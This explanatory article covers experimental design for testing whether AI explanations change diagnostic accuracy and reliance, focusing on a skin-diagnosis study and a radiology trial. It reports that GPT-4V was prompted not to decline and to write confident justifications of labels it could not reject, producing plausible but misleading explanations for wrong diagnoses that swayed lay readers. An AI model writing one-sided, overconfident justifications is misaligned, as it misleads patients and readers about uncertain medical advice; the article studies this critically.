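# How to test whether AI explanations change diagnostic accuracy and trust among lay readers and medical experts

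## What these studies test and why model accuracy cannot answer it

Explanation studies in medical imaging are controlled experiments. People diagnose images with and without help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and some of them also see a justification of the system's answer. Researchers call the participants *readers*, a word from radiology, where doctors "read" scans. A lay reader has no medical training. The AI's *advice* is the diagnosis it predicts for an image, and the *explanation* is whatever appears beside the advice to justify it.

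A deep neural network turns an image into a diagnosis through a very large number of learned values, and no doctor can follow how it does so. Many researchers have therefore called for explainable AI in healthcare, expecting that doctors who see some reasons will trust a good system more and use it better. This is a claim about how people respond, so automated scores of how simple an explanation is, or how closely it matches the model, cannot test it. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) argues for experiments with real users for this reason.

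### One trial, and the effect it is meant to isolate

Suppose a lay reader sees a photograph of a mole and has to say whether it is a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless nevus. The reader chooses nevus and rates how sure they are. The AI then advises melanoma, with 85% confidence, and if the reader was assigned to a group that gets explanations, one appears with the advice. The reader gives a final diagnosis, rates their confidence again and moves on to the next image. The experimenters know the true diagnosis, ideally from a biopsy, and score both answers against it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with members of the public that used this human-first design, and others that used an AI-first design, in which the advice was on the screen from the start.

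Such a trial should isolate the *explanation effect*: the difference in an outcome between readers who get advice with an explanation and readers who get the same advice without one. This effect is easy to confuse with the effect of the advice itself. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate from ultrasound images how far a pregnancy had advanced, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation of it. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The explanation accounts for only 1.4 days of the 9.2-day improvement, a difference that the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Comparing only the first and last stages would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to explainable AI.

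### Four kinds of support

The simplest form of AI support is a prediction with a confidence score, such as "melanoma, 85%". It does not explain the prediction, so it is the baseline for comparing other forms of support.

A heat map colours the regions of the image that most influenced the prediction. The best-known method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, who designed it for convolutional networks, a type of model that passes an image through successive layers of filters. The last of these layers yields a stack of small grids, one for each visual feature that the network has learned to detect, and each grid records where in the image its feature occurs. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for the chosen diagnosis would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied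 by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero, so that only regions in favour of the diagnosis remain:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th grid, αₖ is its weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the networks for which Selvaraju and colleagues give a size, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the whole picture. They note that such a map can easily locate a cat but leave it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". Similarly, a red patch over the edge of a mole does not show whether the irregular border, the colour or a stray hair changed the score. Grad-CAM may also highlight broad regions instead of precise structures, according to the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*. Even so, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations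 in 17 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, with Grad-CAM in seven.

Retrieval shows the reader similar images from the training set. The model represents each image as a long list of numbers, and a search finds the images whose lists are closest to that of the current case. Xu and colleagues displayed three such images per case. The reader can compare them with the mole but has to guess which similarities affected the model's prediction. All the retrieved images also carried the label that the AI had predicted, so when the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the reader saw three melanomas and none of the harmless moles that might have looked just as similar.

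Text from a language model is the easiest of these to read because it names visible features and ties them to the diagnosis in ordinary sentences. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, with instructions to write only an explanation. They did this whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. For one harmless mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote a plausible account of asymmetry and irregular borders. Text produced this way justifies a diagnosis that another system has already made. It does not show how the classifier reached that diagnosis, and it may omit evidence against it.

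### Trust and reliance

An explanation may change how readers regard the AI or what they do with its advice, and these do not always match. *Trust* is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the reader has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, namely how far the advice moves the decision. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022; XAI means explainable AI) takes this distinction from Lee and See's work and adds that researchers can observe reliance directly but usually have to ask people about trust, because it is a psychological state. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or trust it little and have to rely on it anyway.

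The ultrasound study measured trust, reliance, and the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates. Explanations raised that confidence slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, and the share of estimates that agreed with the model rose from 70% to 73%, but neither change was significant. Ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect on trust or reliance. Still, measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look better than measuring only trust.

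### When the reader is right and the AI is wrong

Relying more on an AI's advice is an improvement only when the advice is correct. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. How an explanation can help a reader therefore depends on whether the reader and the AI were each right before it appeared.

| | AI's advice is right | AI's advice is wrong |
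|---|---|---|
| **Reader's first diagnosis is right** | They agree. The reader should stay put, and an explanation has little to add except confidence. | The reader should hold firm. A convincing explanation can do harm here. |
| **Reader's first diagnosis is wrong** | The reader should switch. A convincing explanation can help here. | Neither has the answer. An explanation may entrench the error, or expose it if the stated reasons look weak. |

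The final diagnosis can be right or wrong in every cell, which gives the eight combinations that Raees and Papangelis list. Cases where the reader and the AI initially disagree provide most of the information about reliance. If a reader diagnoses melanoma, then sees the AI predict melanoma and repeats the diagnosis, they may have followed the advice or ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can infer reliance when reader and AI agree from the start. The most worrying disagreement is one in which wrong advice overrides a correct first judgement, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls "negative consultation".

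An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive will lead readers to switch diagnoses more often, whether the advice is correct or wrong. Accuracy will rise among readers who began with a wrong diagnosis and received correct advice, but fall among those who began with a correct diagnosis and received wrong advice. A good explanation would make correct advice more convincing and wrong advice less so, which is harder to achieve. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these two effects, because when the AI is mostly correct, persuasion alone has many more chances to help than to harm and can also raise the average.

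In Xu and colleagues' study, language-model text raised lay readers' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right, compared with 8.6 for the bare prediction. When the AI was wrong, the text lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. The AI was right on ten of every twelve images, so accuracy rose overall by 7.7 points with the text and 4.8 without it, which makes the text look like the better support. If readers had reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, they would have been more accurate with the bare prediction than with the text once the AI was right on fewer than about 58% of images. That figure is only a rough guide, because readers might well grow warier of an AI that erred so often, but the average gain plainly depends as much on the experimenters' choice of images as on the text.

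An average can also hide differences between people. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the mean of their success rates on diseased and healthy cases, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of that spread must be due to chance, since each person judged a limited set of images. Even so, the average gain of 2.8 percentage points would be a poor forecast for any one dermatologist.

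### Why an accurate model does not make an accurate reader

A developer who shows that a model is right on 90% of images has measured one of three quantities that matter. Write *a* for the advice accuracy, the share of images on which the advice is correct. Then:

reader's accuracy with AI = *a* × (share correct when advice is right) + (1 − *a*) × (share correct when advice is wrong)

Tests of the model alone measure its accuracy, *a*, but not how often readers end up correct when its advice is right or when it is wrong, because that depends on what readers do. Suppose *a* is 90%. Readers who always follow the advice score 90%. Readers who end up correct on 70% of the images with right advice and 20% of those with wrong advice score 65%. If those two shares are 95% and 60%, readers score 91.5% and beat the model.

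In real experiments, too, people's accuracy with an AI can vary while the AI's own accuracy stays the same. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy at 73% across different tasks. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the lay readers who most need diagnostic advice would be the worst at judging it.

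Medical readers can rely on AI too much or too little. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters built trust with ten correct suggestions before making 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures show how strongly wrong advice can sway a doctor but don't measure how often it does so in a clinic. Under-reliance appears in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a study of X-rays for a disorder in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. The AI detected 81.7% of cases, while three radiologists detected 49.7% without it and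 47.6% with it, though the share of unaffected children they correctly cleared rose from 77.1% to 93%.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the benefit gets lost. The study gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, but their average performance did not improve with the AI. Their estimates shifted towards its predictions, becoming more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own impression, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Too little weight would by itself only shrink the benefit, but double-counting shared evidence can leave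 a radiologist less accurate with the AI than without it.

The same gap appears across many tasks, most of them outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The team's 2024 review, mostly about older AI, found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 review found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave an explanation. Neither result establishes much about the effect of explanations, because these reviews compare experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 finding exploratory and ask for controlled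 experiments.

### Two research traditions

These experiments draw partly on radiology, which has long compared imaging systems by having several doctors read many cases with each one. A standard comparison is between reading an image with a computer aid and reading the same image without it. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) sets out the method that the US Food and Drug Administration teaches for these multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies. The analysis accounts for differences in readers' skill and cases' difficulty, so its results apply to new readers and new cases. Careful testing matters because a computer aid may not improve accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) examined an earlier generation of aids in everyday use. A summary from Kaiser Permanente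 Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), reports no gain on any measure of accuracy across more than 625,000 mammograms and 271 radiologists.

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, have focused more on explanations and how people respond to them. They typically recruit many untrained participants. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which had an average of about 309 participants each. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, 20 had participants decide once before the advice and once after it, and seven used a simulated AI. These methods make it easy to vary an explanation and measure how decisions change, but they don't show whether doctors would react the same way to cases they would see in practice.

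## A worked case: skin diagnosis by lay people and primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues published their skin-diagnosis experiment in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. A December 2025 preprint contains the full statistical tables. Xu quotes rounded versions of the main results for lay people in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department. These figures match the preprint.

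### Two studies on one plan

The researchers collected their data online in 2024. For Study 1, they recruited 623 lay people through Facebook groups and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of melanoma's warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and answered practice questions with feedback. They then judged whether moles in photographs were melanomas or nevi.

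Study 2 recruited 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, through hospital networks and online platforms for doctors. Their task was much harder. They typed up to three diagnoses for each image, most likely first, while the software suggested matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Two of the researchers, both with medical expertise, marked the answers by hand. *Top-1 accuracy* counts an answer as correct only if the first diagnosis is right, while *top-3 accuracy* counts it if any of the diagnoses is right. A separate group of 320 medical students did the same task.

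Ten of each physician's twelve images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a common rash), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). This choice came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), in which dermatologists' top-1 accuracy on these four diseases was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for dark skin than for light skin.

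The rest of the design was the same in both studies. Each reader saw 12 images, half showing dark skin, and gave diagnoses and confidence ratings for each image in two rounds. The software randomly assigned readers to one of four kinds of support (bare prediction, heat map, similar images or text) and to the human-first or AI-first order. AI-first readers no longer saw the AI's advice in the second round.

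Only the human-first readers gave an unaided diagnosis, so the before-and-after results come from them alone. An even split would put about 78 lay readers and 19 physicians in each of the eight conditions. The lay study produced 14,952 decisions, but each lay reader received wrong advice on only two images, so the estimate of the harm done by text explanations is based on roughly 156 final decisions.

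### A classifier to diagnose and a language model to justify

The researchers trained their own image classifiers on 108,585 photographs from 16 datasets. They used a method that discourages a classifier from relying on features that reveal skin tone. The resulting model distinguished melanoma from nevus with a balanced accuracy of 85% and a gap of 2.1 percentage points between light and dark skin. Ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy but a gap of 9.1 points.

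Lay readers received advice that was right on ten of twelve images, which was close to the classifier's real performance. In Study 2, with physicians, the classifier's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 47.8%, but the researchers selected images on which it would be right about 79% of the time. The physicians therefore saw much more accurate advice than the classifier would normally give.

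The prompt for lay readers told GPT-4V, the language model that wrote the explanations, that the image "is diagnosed as" whatever the classifier had predicted, and asked it to explain why to a lay person in short bullet points about that particular image. GPT-4V had to follow the ABCDE rule, skip any criterion without visual evidence, and list only criteria it was certain of. The prompt also told it not to decline and not to worry about ethical concerns. The prompt for physicians left out the ABCDE rule and asked for an explanation suited to a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology.

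The prompt gave GPT-4V no way to reject a wrong label. It also left out the classifier's confidence, so the request was the same whether the prediction was doubtful or nearly certain. Requiring certainty probably removed some useful hedging as well. If a mole's border was only slightly irregular, the model could leave the border out or describe it as irregular without qualification, but it could not easily call the irregularity a weak sign. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. They also report that the texts rarely described signs that were absent and more often cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out.

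The experiment therefore tested only one-sided explanations. Readers might have responded quite differently to a text that gave the evidence for and against melanoma, or to one that reported the classifier's uncertainty.

GPT-4V is now an old model, but it is still reasonable to use a classifier for the diagnosis and a language model for the explanation. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave images of 200 biopsied lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable models available that October. Each diagnosed about 42% of the lesions correctly. Lynch also fine-tuned an image classifier with a 2015 design on public skin images, and it diagnosed 62% correctly. A 2026 language model's explanations might be more or less persuasive than GPT-4V's.

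### Lay readers became more accurate and easier to lead

Lay readers diagnosed 69.7% of images correctly on their own and 75.8% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 83.3% by copying the AI every time. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles (nevi), where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI helped people avoid false alarms, but there is no good evidence that it helped them catch more cancers.

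The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unaided diagnosis to the one made with each kind of support. The physicians' figures are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and experience.

| Support | Lay readers, all images | Lay readers, advice right | Lay readers, advice wrong | Physicians, top-1 | Physicians, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
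| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Every kind of support improved lay accuracy compared with no AI, and text improved it most. However, the explanation effect of text was only 2.9 points, with a p-value of 0.102. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of support worked equally well, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The experiment therefore did not establish that any explanation improved average accuracy more than AI support without an explanation.

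The study's best-known result is that text explanations raised accuracy more than the bare prediction did when the AI's advice was correct, and lowered it more when the advice was wrong. Neither difference is significant by itself (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108), but the combined effect is. The gap between the gain and the loss was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 points with the bare prediction, a difference of 11.3 points (95% CI 1.0 to 21.6, p = 0.032).

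A reader who ignored the AI would be equally accurate whether it was right or wrong, so the distance would be zero. A wider distance therefore means that readers followed the AI more closely. The result is fairly good evidence that text made lay readers more inclined to follow advice, whether right or wrong. It is weaker evidence for either claim separately, that text helps when the AI is right or that it harms when the AI is wrong. The study also compared heat maps and similar images separately with the bare prediction, so this was one of three tests. A standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017, which this result does not meet.

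Xu and colleagues also examined whether lay readers could tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists scored the explanations from one to five for correctness and informativeness, with only fair to moderate agreement. The researchers classed an explanation as low quality if either average was below three. When the advice was correct, low-quality text raised accuracy by about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps did, and about 9 points more than low-quality similar images. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly when they were high quality. Lay people seem to accept a poor explanation more readily when it is written as text.

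Zewe (2026) goes further in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writing that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The statistics do not support so strong a claim, because the researchers found no significant difference when they tested whether text's advantage over similar images was larger for low-quality explanations (p = 0.369). Zewe also writes that non-experts trusted the text whether it was right or wrong, but these results measure reliance, not trust.

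### Physicians gained more from the AI and least from the text

Physicians working alone put the correct disease first for 11.5% of images and among their three diagnoses for 16.1%. These scores are low but not unusual. The primary care physicians in Groh and colleagues' experiment scored 13% and 17% on a similar set of diseases, and even board-certified dermatologists scored only 27% and 37%. With the AI, the physicians' top-1 accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points to 33.0%, and their top-3 accuracy by 43.5 points to 59.6%.

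Text explanations were associated with the smallest top-1 gain, 8.1 points below the gain from the prediction alone. The confidence interval for this difference runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The preprint's main text gives a p-value of 0.268 and its supplementary table gives 0.205, but neither is close to significant. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. This is true of the top-1 averages, but the data are also compatible with text making no difference or helping slightly. On top-3 accuracy, physicians with heat maps gained more than those with the prediction alone, so the ranking depends on the score used.

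When the advice was wrong, the physicians' top-1 accuracy barely changed under any kind of support. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, but the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and had little room to fall. The physicians were also slow to accept correct advice. Always entering the AI's prediction first would have scored about 80%, more than twice what they achieved. They often listed a correct suggestion second or third, which is why top-3 accuracy rose so much more. Physicians who give little weight to any advice will look resilient to wrong advice, but they will also benefit less from correct advice.

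Text may have made the physicians even more cautious. Their gain from correct advice was 10 points smaller with text than with the prediction alone, and their result on wrong advice was 2.8 points better. This is the opposite of the lay pattern, but neither difference is significant, and neither is the combined test (p = 0.117). With so few physicians in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

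### Skin tone

Unaided lay readers were 3.3 percentage points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin. With the AI, the gap was 1.7 points. The gap in physicians' top-1 accuracy was 4.6 points without the AI and 2.9 with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that a well-trained AI can reduce disparities in diagnosis as well as raise accuracy.

The paper's case for lay readers is that the gap between light and dark skin was significant before the AI's advice (p = 0.007) but not after it (p = 0.166). This does not show that the gap shrank, because a small change in an uncertain estimate can move its p-value across the significance threshold. The relevant test compares the AI's benefit on dark skin with its benefit on light skin. It gave p = 0.356 for lay readers and p = 0.641 for physicians. The direction is encouraging, but chance could easily account for it.

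Also, no reader received advice from a classifier without the fairness training, so the experiment cannot show what that training contributed. Groh and colleagues found that AI support widened the gap for primary care physicians, even though their classifier was about equally accurate across skin tones. They tested two versions of the AI, one that was right on 47% of images and one that they artificially improved to 84%. According to Xu and colleagues, the gap grew with the weaker version and shrank with the stronger one. If so, the accuracy of the advice may matter as much for fairness as how evenly the AI's errors fall across skin tones.

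### Confidence

Confidence should be higher when a reader is more likely to be right. Text and the bare prediction each raised lay readers' average confidence by about 1.9 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, confidence was less closely linked to accuracy for lay readers with text than for those with other kinds of support (p < 0.001).

Physicians showed a more favourable pattern. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was close to zero without AI (0.084) and moderate with text (0.494), a significant difference (p = 0.018). Xu and colleagues report that the benefit held even when the advice was wrong. They suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about each case.

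This result comes from comparing text with no AI at all, so it does not separate the effect of the text from that of the accompanying prediction. The correlation of 0.494 had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a sample of only about 26, presumably one data point for each physician. A correlation is also a limited measure of calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Physicians who averaged 80% confidence but were right a third of the time would be badly overconfident, even if the most confident were also the most accurate.

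### What the comparison of lay people and physicians can support

Each study randomly assigned participants to different kinds of support, so its results can be used to compare those kinds within that study. Nobody can randomly assign medical training, and the two groups also did different tasks. Lay readers chose between two answers and began at nearly 70% accuracy, while physicians chose from hundreds and began at 11.5%. The studies also used different classifiers and different prompts for the text. Xu and colleagues say that the two studies are not directly comparable. Any of these differences could have produced the contrast between persuadable lay people and resilient physicians, even if expertise played no part.

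The study included medical students to address this problem, since they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called readers "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential readers was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among readers who said they knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). This is the study's best evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. However, the analysis pooled all four kinds of support, so it does not show that expertise protects against persuasive text in particular.

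The detailed results do not show resilience rising steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI describes it as increasing directly with experience. Readers with 10 to 20 years of experience deferred less often than those with one to three years, but readers with five to ten years, or with more than 20, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. Very few participants can have had more than 20 years of experience, so the data provide little evidence about them.

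Xu suggests that the contrast arises because physicians check the AI's reasons against what they already know, while lay people use those reasons to form an opinion. This is plausible and fits the finding that poor text still influenced lay readers. But the experiment recorded diagnoses and confidence, which don't show how readers used the explanations. Interviewing readers or asking them to think aloud could examine the idea more directly.

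Columbia DBMI applies the findings to patients who arrive at the clinic convinced by a chatbot. The experiment is at most suggestive about such patients, because its lay readers judged photographs of strangers' moles and read a fixed list of reasons. They could not mention that a mole had recently changed or ask follow-up questions, such as what else it might be.

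## Choosing the comparison that isolates the explanation

Xu and colleagues included a group of physicians who saw the AI's prediction without any text, and that group's results showed that the AI's diagnoses could account for the whole improvement. If the study had compared physicians who got text explanations only with physicians working alone, the text would have seemed very effective.

A comparison with unaided readers adds two effects together:

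gain over no AI = effect of the advice + explanation effect

A group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation lets researchers subtract the effect of the advice itself, but only if both groups see the same diagnoses. Otherwise, the estimated effect of the explanation still includes part of the advice's effect.

### Five arms

Each group in such an experiment is called an *arm*. A full design has five arms, each differing from the previous one in only one way.

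| Arm | What readers see | Rival cause that the arm removes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The image | Easy images or skilled readers, which give high scores without any AI |
| Advice only | The image and the AI's diagnosis | The diagnosis itself, and the belief that an AI is helping |
| Advice with confidence | The same, plus a figure such as "85%" | Information about how far to rely on this particular diagnosis |
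| Placebo explanation | The same, plus a text as long as the real explanation that gives no reasons | The presence of more text, and the time it takes to read |
| Explanation | The same diagnosis and figure, plus the real explanation | None, since this is the arm under test |

The no-AI arm shows whether the system helps at all, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy it. It is a poor baseline for more specific questions, because readers in the other arms also know they have an AI. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers told them to expect poor performance from it. Readers in the advice-only arm expect the same help as readers who get explanations, so comparing those two arms removes the effect of that expectation.

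The confidence figure needs its own arm, without an explanation, because readers can use the figure to judge when to doubt the AI. If only the explanation arm shows it, any effect it has will be attributed to the explanation. The figure can also change the effect of an explanation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students to choose drugs for 15 written cases each, with advice from the language model GPT-4o that was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the top two options with probabilities. Half of each group also got an explanation.

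Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The loss from wrong advice was 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and 3.1 among those who did not. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation led students to treat "70%" as certain, even though showing uncertainty should have made them more careful. An explanation effect measured without probabilities may therefore not hold for a product that displays them.

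Five arms need a lot of readers. A team with enough readers for only two should compare advice with confidence against the same advice with an explanation added. The placebo is the next arm to add. The no-AI arm is the easiest to drop, since readers who give a diagnosis before seeing the advice already provide an unaided baseline.

The simplest way to keep the advice constant is to produce each diagnosis once, store it, and attach the different explanations to it. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) did this in an experiment on judging whether news items were true. The AI's verdict on each item was the same in every arm that had AI support. When the verdict was wrong, readers' final answers matched it about 61% of the time, whether they saw only the prediction or a display that highlighted the influential words. The highlighting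 apparently did not protect readers from wrong advice, and differences in the verdicts cannot have hidden a benefit.

### A trial in which the advice changed with the explanation

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and typed their answers as free text. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. One arm of 24 radiologists worked without AI, and the others read text from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The *standard* prompt asked the model to diagnose the patient. The *differential* prompt produced five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The *reasoning* prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation.

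Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than the standard arm (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than the differential arm (3.2 to 16.3). The standard output alone accounts for 5.0 of the 12.2 points, so the explanation may account for the remaining 7.2.

The standard output often included a brief rationale, so even this is not quite a comparison with bare advice. The larger problem is that the researchers ran GPT-4 separately with each prompt, so its diagnoses changed along with its explanations. For example, for a patient whose eye melanoma had spread, the reasoning output gave metastatic ocular melanoma, the standard output gave metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye, and the differential listed metastatic carcinoma first.

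| | Standard | Differential | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's top diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Average length of text | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed correct advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

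The reasoning arm had correct advice on 16 cases and the standard arm on 15. One case in 20 is worth at most 5 points of a group's accuracy, and it is worth that much only if everybody gets it right with correct advice and nobody does with wrong advice. More generally:

points from the extra case = 5 × (share correct with right advice − share correct with wrong advice)

Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time. If 20% of them would have found the right diagnosis despite wrong advice, the extra case accounts for 5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 3.5 points, or about half of the 7.2. If 50% would have found it, the case accounts for 2 points. Either way, the reasoning itself may have contributed to the remainder. But the confidence interval for the 7.2 points starts at 0.3, so subtracting even half a point leaves a result compatible with no effect.

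The comparison with the differential format is even weaker. The reasoning arm had three more correct top diagnoses, which could account for up to 15 points, more than the whole 9.7-point difference. However, the differential listed the right diagnosis for 16 of the 20 cases, so readers willing to look past the first entry had a better chance than the 65% suggests.

### What the further analyses can answer

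Spitzer and colleagues anticipated this objection. They ran a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were correct, and reasoning kept its advantage, with odds of a right answer about 1.7 times as high as with the standard output (p = 0.016). This analysis estimates how the formats would compare if the advice were equally good, which is the comparison that matters here. The estimate assumes that correct advice helps about the same amount on every case. If the reasoning prompt succeeded on a case that few radiologists could solve alone, correct advice helped more than usual there, and some of that benefit would be wrongly attributed to the format.

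They also repeated the comparison using only cases on which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or incorrect in every format. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the differential. Reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This comparison is fairer because it does not need a statistical model to adjust for differences in how often the advice was correct. However, the percentages imply that only eight of the 20 cases remained. Radiologists with AI got nearly all of them right, so the AI must have been right on all or almost all of them. The analysis therefore had little room to detect a benefit, and it cannot show whether reasoning helps doctors reject wrong advice. The differential format did best on these cases but worst of the AI formats overall, which suggests that its less accurate diagnoses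 caused much of its poor overall result.

The researchers also defend the uneven accuracy as a strength. They argue that changing the prompt in real use changes both the diagnosis and the explanation, so the experiment should let both vary. This is reasonable for a hospital choosing between two prompts, and the original 7.2 points estimate what it would gain. But the estimate partly reflects one prompt being accurate in 16 cases and the other in 15, a difference that another set of 20 cases could easily reverse. The team's test of that difference gave p = 0.705. A newer model might also be equally accurate with both prompts.

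None of these analyses supports the study's account of why reasoning helped. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of them work, told the public that short answers can foster misplaced confidence. Yet radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with reasoning (30%) as with the short standard output (25–31%). Reasoning appears to protect against wrong advice only when compared with the list of five diagnoses. Compared with the standard output, it mainly led radiologists to follow correct advice more often, and slightly more of the advice they received was correct.

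The researchers could have made the trial much more informative with a small change, by generating the reasoning text once for each case and showing one arm the full text and another arm only its final diagnosis. Both arms would then have had advice that was right on 16 of 20 cases, and the explanation would still have been the reasoning the model wrote in reaching the diagnosis.

### Length and reading time

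Even if both arms had received the same AI diagnoses, one would still have had three times as much to read. A radiologist given 189 words probably spends longer on a case than one given 63, and may look at the scan again to check what the text describes. That second look could improve the radiologist's diagnosis even if the reasons in the text were useless.

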